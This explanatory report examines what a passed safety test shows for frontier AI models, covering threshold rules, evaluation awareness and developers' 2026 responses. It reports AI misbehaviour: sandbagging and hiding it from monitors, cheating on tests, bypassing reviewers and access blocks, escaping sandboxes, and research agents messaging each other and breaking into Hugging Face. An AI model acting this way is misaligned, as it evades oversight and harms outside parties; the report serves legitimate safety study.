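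A threshold rule can also lead to a different decision than a cost-benefit calculation. In the example, there is still a 14% chance of danger after a pass on the weak test, and the monitoring is worth nearly twice its cost, but a developer that follows only the rule does not have to buy it.

Much depends on who has to prove what. If a company must add safeguards only once it has shown that a model is dangerous, any doubt favours going ahead. If it must add them unless it can rule the danger out, doubt favours the safeguards. OpenAI has moved towards the stricter rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal requirements, treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It also reports that OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, with no direct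 evidence that the model had got there. (In that document, "passing" a test means scoring well on a dangerous task, which is the opposite of its meaning here.)

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company followed this practice with Astra. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at the High level for hacking. With Astra, a few days of strong results were enough to trigger the extra monitoring and the pauses. Under a rule that required proof, OpenAI could have kept the cheaper safeguards while it ran more tests.

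OpenAI does not say how low the chance of danger must be to count as "ruled out". In the example, a developer that accepts a 5% chance that the model is dangerous can skip the monitoring after a pass on the better test. A developer that insists on 0.5% could skip it only if the test flagged about 98% of dangerous models. Both could honestly say that they had followed the rule. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objected that the 2025 text doesn't settle how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

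Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI, the first version promised a pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next level of ability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was far enough below the thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

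The rewritten policy, which took effect two weeks later, requires regular reports on the risk from all of Anthropic's released models, so passing a test no longer removes the need for these reports. The thresholds now appear in a table of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

By November 2026 Anthropic had gone further in separating its threshold decisions from tests of individual models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents Anthropic issued a day apart. In one, Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the AI research threshold, though it was uncertain. In the other, a filing for its stock market listing, it had decided that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A developer that decides this way can't avoid a threshold through a good test result on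 its current model. But it has to trust its own forecast, which outsiders will find even harder to check than a test score.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Under such a rule, a good test score would be one piece of evidence, and the developer would have to pay for the rest of the argument whatever the score. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

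### When success looks like proof

Organisations can also come to rely on good results without anyone deciding to. The best-known study of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

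Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the shuttle's seals. They first found damage after a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied it, decided that the joint had enough margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Later shuttles came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, so the engineers came to accept somewhat worse damage too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

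She argued that people mostly followed the rules and held the formal reviews, rejecting the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying in such cold weather. They had signs that the seals worked less well in the cold but could not prove it, and by then the burden of proof had shifted to whoever wanted to stop a launch.

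The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Challenger disaster happened on the programme's 25th flight. Even if every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been more than a third.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy, published in October 2024, shows a mild version of the same pattern. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and the tests in one area were not designed to give the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The revised policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three.

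Each of these decisions is defensible. Anthropic's reason for the longer interval was that rushed tests are worse, and it published its lapses when it could have kept quiet. But a company that departs from a standard, finds that no harm resulted and then relaxes the standard is following the pattern Vaughan described, and that pattern can repeat.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to give early warning. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if Google has learned something about the danger, but it would be a mistake to move the threshold because the last few alerts came to nothing.

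The people who run safety tests may also consider them a chore. When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, critics noticed that the company had run its safety tests on a different version from the one it released. An OpenAI engineer who posts as "roon" explained that progress was so fast that the company had to write more safety reports, and that the tests served to certify that models weren't dangerous. A developer who is already sure a model is safe has little reason to spend another week testing it.

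Hurried testing can then reinforce that confidence. In the earlier example, if haste cuts the share of dangerous models that the test flags from 80% to 40%, the share of all models that pass rises from 80% to 88%. The staff see more good results and have even less reason to be careful with the next test.

An automated test that takes an afternoon gives staff little reason to cut corners. OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them, to speed up releases. But a company that runs the same quick test on every model may stop asking whether it is still the right test.

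### Losses that fall on outsiders

The calculation at the start of this section includes only the developer's own losses. The harms that safety frameworks cover are much larger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of that harm would fall on people who never dealt with OpenAI, and no company could fully compensate for it.

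Suppose the accident in the example costs the company 500 and everyone else another 1,500. After a pass on the better test, the monitoring is still worth 20 to the company, but it is worth 0.05 × 2,000 × 0.80 = 80 to the company and outsiders combined. The company therefore skips a safeguard whose total benefit is more than twice its cost. When everyone's losses are counted, the monitoring is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above about 1.9%, compared with 7.5% when only the company's losses are counted. The test would have to flag about 93% of dangerous models before a pass could justify going without the monitoring.

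Google calls the safety and security of frontier models a "global public good", meaning something that benefits everyone, including those who didn't pay for it. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods because each pays the whole cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit. Google adds that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless every developer of similarly capable models adopts them.

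The developer's calculation also leaves out some benefits. If a model helps doctors or small businesses, they lose something each month the developer holds it back, and the developer collects only part of that value in sales. So a company that ignores outsiders won't necessarily be too careless. But if a model could cause thousands of deaths, the losses the company ignores are probably much larger than the benefits it ignores from releasing the model a few months earlier.

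A developer does bear some of the losses when its models harm outsiders. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and then checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI also spent money and research time repairing its own systems. A developer that expects such losses has a stronger reason to keep a safeguard after its model passes a test.

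### The case for spending less after a good result

The purpose of a test is to let a developer spend less on safety after a good result. If the developer would pay for every safeguard whatever the result, its only reason to test would be to learn something for later.

In the example, a company that always buys the monitoring spends 30 per model and loses an average of 20 to accidents, for a total of 50. If it buys the monitoring only after a failed test, it spends an average of 6 on monitoring and loses an average of 36 to accidents, for a total of 42. Relying on a good test therefore saves it 8 per model, even though a few dangerous models pass and go unmonitored.

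That result depends on two assumptions questioned earlier, that the test is reliable and that the company bears the full cost of an accident. If the test flags only 40% of dangerous models and the company still trusts it, the company's total cost rises to about 72, more than if it had never tested and always monitored. If the test is good but each accident costs outsiders another 1,500, the company still saves 8, but the combined cost to the company and outsiders rises from 110 to 150.

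The developer can also spend the money saved on reducing a larger risk. Suppose another danger has a 10% chance of costing the company 1,000, and spending 30 on it would halve that chance. That spending is worth 50, compared with 20 for monitoring the model that passed. A safety team with a fixed budget would be right to move the money. Keeping it on monitoring would leave the company less safe and burden customers and researchers with safeguards that protect against very little.

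This argument holds only if the money saved stays in the safety budget. A developer that passes a hacking test might spend the savings on better protection against biological weapons or on a larger training run. A threshold rule doesn't by itself determine which, and outsiders usually can't see where the money went. Google's standard that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation", allows either.

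### Which developers respond to evidence

A developer that cuts safety spending after passing a test may be reallocating resources sensibly or avoiding the expense, depending partly on what it wants. In the 2026 paper *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, models a developer that can make its AI safer by making it less useful, but will give up only so much usefulness. Someone who wants more safety can either find techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more.

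A developer might have a limited budget for safety for two different reasons. A **rushed reasonable developer** shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is under pressure, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks it would be disastrous to let it catch up. A developer with **limited political will** cares much less about the risks, and makes concessions on safety because its staff or others have some influence over it.

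The earlier calculation can represent both developers. Suppose the rushed developer counts the full loss of 2,000, including what outsiders would suffer. It counts monitoring as 100, which is the original 30 plus 70 for the harm it expects if the delay lets a reckless rival catch up. The developer with limited will counts monitoring as the usual 30 but the loss as only 100, because it doubts that the accident would be serious or expects others to bear most of it.

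| | Rushed reasonable developer | Developer with limited political will |
|---|---|---|
| Loss it counts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Cost it counts | 100 | 30 |
| Break-even chance of danger | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| After a pass on the better test (5%) | Skips the monitoring | Skips the monitoring |
| After a pass on the weak test (14%) | Buys it | Skips it |
| With no test at all (20%) | Buys it | Skips it |
| After a fail on the better test (80%) | Buys it | Buys it |

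After a good result, both developers skip the monitoring, so an outsider who sees only that decision can't tell them apart. They differ when someone shows that the test was weaker than they thought. The rushed developer then buys the monitoring, because the chance of danger has risen from 5% to 14%, past its break-even point. The other developer doesn't, because it would have skipped the monitoring even without a test. Only something close to proof of danger would change its decision.

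Shlegeris argues that the rushed developer can shift its effort between risks as it learns more about which are real. If it finds that its models are more likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals), it can accept a greater risk of falling behind to guard against that. He adds that making such a developer more capable should lead it to spend more on safety, because further gains in capability are worth less to it. He expects this effect to be weak in practice because companies' advances leak to their rivals.

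Evidence can also persuade a developer with limited will if the developer shares the advocate's values and only disagrees about how likely the danger is. A convincing demonstration will then change the developer's mind, and it will be grateful for the help. Shlegeris is not very hopeful about this, because he expects the evidence on misalignment to be confusing enough for developers to partly discredit it. If the disagreement is about values, someone has to pressure the developer. Shlegeris thinks this works best when valuable employees can threaten to quit, since they can choose which safeguards to ask for and see whether the company keeps its word.

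A pass weakens that pressure, because employees then have to explain why they want protection against a danger that the company has tested for and not found. It also increases the pressure needed. In the example, after a pass on the weak test, the monitoring is worth about 11 to the developer with limited will, so the pressure would have to be worth another 19 to make up the difference. After a pass on the better test, the monitoring is worth only 4, and the pressure would have to be worth 26.

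Pressure from people who can't judge the details also gives a company an incentive to satisfy them, which may take much less than reducing the risk. A passed test suits this purpose because it is easy to announce and hard for an outsider to question. Shlegeris therefore doubts that a rule capping the risk a company may impose would work as intended. He expects AI companies to run around a 10 or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, which regulators would never knowingly allow, so he would almost certainly think an assessment was wrong if it put a company under the legal limit.

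Real companies are mixtures of the two kinds, and it is hard to tell from a company's behaviour after a disaster which kind it is closer to, because both respond to strong evidence. Either kind might have widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI did. A company's behaviour is more informative when a test comes back clean and the company has only its own doubts about the test to go on. Anthropic's sabotage report on a model it had judged to be below the threshold is a small example of acting on such doubts, though writing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than holding a model back.

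## How much does a passed test show?

A passed test should leave more or less doubt depending on what the developer tested. An ability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended network. A behaviour test checks whether the model does something it shouldn't when it gets the chance, such as deleting files without permission. A model can pass an ability test because it is too weak to do harm. Passing a behaviour test doesn't rule out the ability to do harm, so the developer may be relying on the model to keep behaving well.

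### Tests of what a model can do

If testers watch a model break into a network, they know that it can. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The hacking results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, show how much a test result can depend on the effort put into the test. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the lab's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, though on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official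 release. Irregular's results on hardened targets alone would have made a much weaker case for putting Astra at the Critical level.

Safety training can also make a model look weaker than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and a score of 80% suggests a dangerous level of ability. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. For the next level up, it also tests a version of the model that does not refuse, but it is hard to know what score should count as dangerous. OpenAI set its provisional thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

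A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told it to hide this as well, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that if it did try in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

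The same worry came up with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Its scores slipped slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, found some improvements and some declines. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the best explanation is that the model recognized it was being tested and did worse than it could have. But testers will also get different results if they ask different questions or put different amounts of effort into drawing out a model's abilities, so the disagreement is only weak evidence for his explanation.

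Ability tests sometimes overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspects that it remembered some of them from training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran hacking challenges on five of them, and all five sometimes cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as minimums, because its monitor may have missed some cases. Undetected cheating makes a model look more able than it is. For decisions about safeguards, overestimating a model's ability is less harmful than underestimating it, since it leads a developer to add protection it didn't need.

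A pass also goes out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI stressed that even this result was a minimum. It tested versions without the public models' guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result measures what the model can do and is only weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from it.

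### Tests of what a model does

Astra's behaviour scores were much better than its predecessor's. OpenAI's computer-use benchmark puts a model in realistic office software for email, messaging, browsing, sales and project management. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of these tasks, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The system card has several similar results.

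| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the rules on asking permission that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or an access block | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on systems outside the task, during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
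| Following improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The second row is closer to what customers experience, and it shows a smaller improvement. Clear rules about when to ask permission had already removed more than half of Sol's harmful outcomes but barely changed Astra's.

Astra's 0% on hacking problems got the most attention, since OpenAI built that test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest problems it could find and planted a second, easier target outside the assigned one. Sol's rate varied with the version of the test, from 48% in the launch announcement to 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% after a later update. Astra's was zero each time. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in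 other settings.

One reason is that if none of n independent trials goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the last row of the table, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks and never saw misbehaviour of the worst grade, in which an action forms part of a broader harmful plan. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a model that handled ten million such tasks a day would produce about 550 cases a day.

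This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test. No number of trials can check that assumption if the model can distinguish trials from real use.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It became a public issue when *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that this had lowered the model's deception rates, and Anthropic called for more realistic tests. In February 2026 Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 but ran into the same problem, according to *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026).

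Apollo tested Astra for three days in six scenarios that tempt a model to deceive people or sabotage work. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples at OpenAI's second-highest reasoning effort setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

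A popular account of this result is mostly right but goes too far in places. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rodriguez (2026) said that Astra could tell it was being tested "around half the time", and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. The "half" figure matches Apollo's result at the highest setting but doesn't hold for all tests. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning contained signs of awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them.

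The second claim turns a statement about one set of results into a verdict on the whole model. Apollo said that its low numbers were weak evidence about alignment. Other outside testers did reach findings, some of them unfavourable. Rodriguez said that OpenAI's praise of Astra's alignment rested entirely on tests that Astra "could often tell were tests". That description fits Apollo's scenarios better than the replayed tasks. But she and Apollo agree on her main point, that good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret when the model knows it is being tested.

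The awareness rate doesn't rise steadily from model to model. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo found awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 got 27.7% in the later comparison with Astra, so the rate depends heavily on the scenarios and settings. A lower rate can also mean that the model still notices the test but has stopped writing that down. OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz argues that developers should now assume later Astra models always know they are being tested.

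### How much of the improvement survives

Suppose, pessimistically, that Astra behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the office tasks, all of its harmful outcomes come from the rest, and

rate when unaware = observed rate ÷ (1 − a)

If a is one half, Astra's published 3.4% becomes 6.8%, still well below Sol's 18.8%. For there to be no real improvement, Astra would have to recognise about 82% of the tasks and Sol none of them. Under the default rules, where Sol scored 8.0% and Astra 3.0%, recognising about 63% would be enough. If Sol also recognised some tests and behaved better in them, its real rates were higher than its scores, and both break-even figures go up.

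The figure of one half comes from Apollo's scenarios, so it is a guess here. The formula also assumes that Astra is equally likely to recognize tempting and dull tasks as tests. If it mostly recognizes the tempting ones, the tasks it believes are real are mostly dull, and 6.8% is too low.

OpenAI did a more direct check on the replayed coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written something about a test, the drop was about 57%, so the improvement there did not come from tasks in which Astra openly suspected a test. But OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and Astra writes less of it than Sol, the older model. Some of the drop may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed in Astra but would have caught in Sol. This is less of a problem for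 the office tasks, where testers can count what the model did to the accounts and files.

How much a passed test shows also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour it sees in coding to overeagerness and a loose reading of the user's instructions. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A model has no particular reason to avoid this sort of mistake only during tests, so much of the measured reduction in carelessness is probably real.

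The scores are much weaker evidence about a model that has a reason to behave well until its release, because it would do well on the office tasks whatever it intended to do afterwards. If half of all dangerous models behaved this way, the better test in the earlier example would be no more useful than the weak one, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous would be 14% instead of 5%. Dangerous models may also be better than harmless ones at recognising tests, in which case a pass is even weaker evidence of safety.

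### Reasoning that is harder to read

Testers mostly learn that a model suspects a test by reading its reasoning, so they undercount these suspicions if the model thinks without writing. Astra can do a good deal without writing. In tests reported in OpenAI's card, AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. Astra could solve problems with a difficulty of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitors, and it warned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training.

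AISI's forecast *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe ways oversight could degrade. By December, AISI was reporting that oversight had begun to degrade. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that let a monitor catch a model are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

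AISI also told models to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. Recent models escaped the weakest sandboxes unnoticed much more often than earlier ones. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that the monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps, and that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

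Monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions remain fairly strong against blatant misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target in its hacking test, such a monitor caught every successful attack. These monitors are weak against sandbagging, where the model's only action is to give a wrong answer. A developer can therefore put more trust in a clean record on theft or sabotage than in a low score on an ability test that the model had a reason to fail.

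When OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do "gets harder" as they become more capable, and that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers also have little time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run large tests before the deadline. Larger tests also use more compute, and some require expensive purchases. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder hacking test that used unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would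 be bidding against governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributed many of these problems to companies granting access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side."

The Astra tests fit this description. Apollo could read the model's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing. AISI did not complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. It had planned to use summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing on long hacking runs.

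In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. The riskiest tests were therefore on hold when OpenAI released Astra.

Outsiders may also test a different version from the one customers get, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. Apollo tested a version of Astra described in the system card as near-final and representative. If OpenAI made only small changes after that, Apollo's results should apply to the released model, but outsiders have to trust that the version was representative. A developer can also change a model's refusals or default instructions after release, and the office tasks show that instructions alone can halve a model's rate of harmful outcomes.

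### What would make a pass worth more

Developers and testers have proposed several remedies, and the most obvious is to make tests more realistic. AISI tried hard to do this with Astra, simulating a difficult hacking challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra still often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. Realistic tests are expensive to build, and more capable models can notice smaller flaws in them.

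Drawing tests from real use seems to make them much more realistic. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI kept each real conversation up to its last turn and had the new model write that turn, while another model imitated the tools' responses. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real ending from a pair, the judge picked the replayed one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's awareness rate was 9.6%, far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

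The method has found problems too. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, even though it had fewer serious flags overall. But the replays cover the ordinary coding work of OpenAI's staff, which offers few chances to do something catastrophic, and they can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity, where it may appear even if the model writes nothing. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and, according to the website remio, found signs of it in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behaviour tests, including some where the model had given no written hint. Testers can then set aside those runs and see whether the model behaves worse in the others. They still have to trust the tool that reads the activity, and knowing that a model recognised a test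 doesn't tell them what it would have done otherwise. In December, AISI's view was that no other method could yet fully replace readable reasoning.

Outside replication has produced the sharpest disagreement with OpenAI's own scores. OpenAI's hacking test and AISI's simulated challenge both checked whether a model stuck on a hard problem will attack something it has no permission to touch. In OpenAI's test, Astra never did, and it looked far safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported.

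The wording of the task accounts for some of this. In one comparison, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A customer who writes careful instructions would see much safer behavior from the model than one who doesn't.

Evaluation awareness may also account for some of it. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were simulated, the 29.2% overstates the danger. But OpenAI's card also records that, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that makes that mistake can do real damage. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on the question when OpenAI published the card.

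## What have developers done after their models passed or failed tests?

Because a pass can mean many different things, it helps to look at what companies do after testing. Almost everything publicly known about this concerns OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In July it tested one of them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, and that model did most of the damage that followed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI used fewer safeguards than it puts on customers' models because it wanted to learn what the model could do. It had blocked the agents (copies of the model, each working on a problem) from the internet and meant them to work separately.

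The test included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They left messages for one another in software that OpenAI ran, used flaws in that software to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers in search of data connected with the test. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in.

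These tests fell outside the work that OpenAI considered riskiest and monitored most closely, so the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors.

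Adding some of the missing safeguards might have distorted the test. When OpenAI used ChatGPT's standard instructions and software on the same problems, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more, but a test that includes them may no longer measure the most a model can do. A monitor that only watches doesn't have this drawback. It mainly requires more compute, and a fifth more compute on one set of tests would probably have cost OpenAI much less than the training time it later gave up.

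In this case, the test was of the sandbox in which the agents worked. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before using it, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI was in much the same position as the developer in the earlier example that skips monitoring after passing a weak test.

Better monitors alone might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble. In late May one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using their message board to move through the network. The people on duty decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the software that held the messages. The security team rebuilt it and hacking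 tests resumed, but the leaders handling the crash did not realise what the agents had been using it for. None of these signs had yet involved known harm to anyone outside the company, and staff treated them as problems to repair between runs, as NASA had treated the damaged seals on the space shuttle.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It quarantined the research model, moved staff to security and alignment, and extended its monitors to tests like the ones that had gone wrong. It is also making wider use of automated graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, to make agents less likely to keep searching for an answer that may not exist.

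### Slowing Astra

While OpenAI was repairing its systems, it got worrying results from Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, at which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

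*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile trained Astra to resist people trying to trick it into helping with attacks. In testing, Astra refused 91.5% of such attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter refusals for accounts it considered higher-risk and deployed monitors that could interrupt a customer's task. It warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking.

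The restrictions probably cost OpenAI sales in a business it was trying to build. Only a small group of testers got Astra's full hacking abilities at first, although OpenAI regards selling AI for defence against hackers as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access later, so it may only have postponed some of these sales. The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement, but outsiders would need the original launch date to know how many of those days OpenAI lost.

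Astra also did much better than its predecessor on tests of behaviour. OpenAI still extended monitoring to customers' use of the model, although it could have used those results to argue for lighter monitoring. It said it wanted future models to behave well enough never to trigger these monitors. This is the clearest example in the 2026 record of a developer keeping a safeguard after a model had done well, but it is an imperfect one because Astra's hacking ability meant that OpenAI's framework required the safeguards anyway.

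The effect of the breach is also hard to separate from the effect of the test. OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down in August, but two weeks later it described the training pause as a response to the breach. The framework would have required some slowdown for Astra anyway, but OpenAI might have been slower to invoke it if its agents hadn't just broken into another company.

### Anthropic's report and Anthropic's pause

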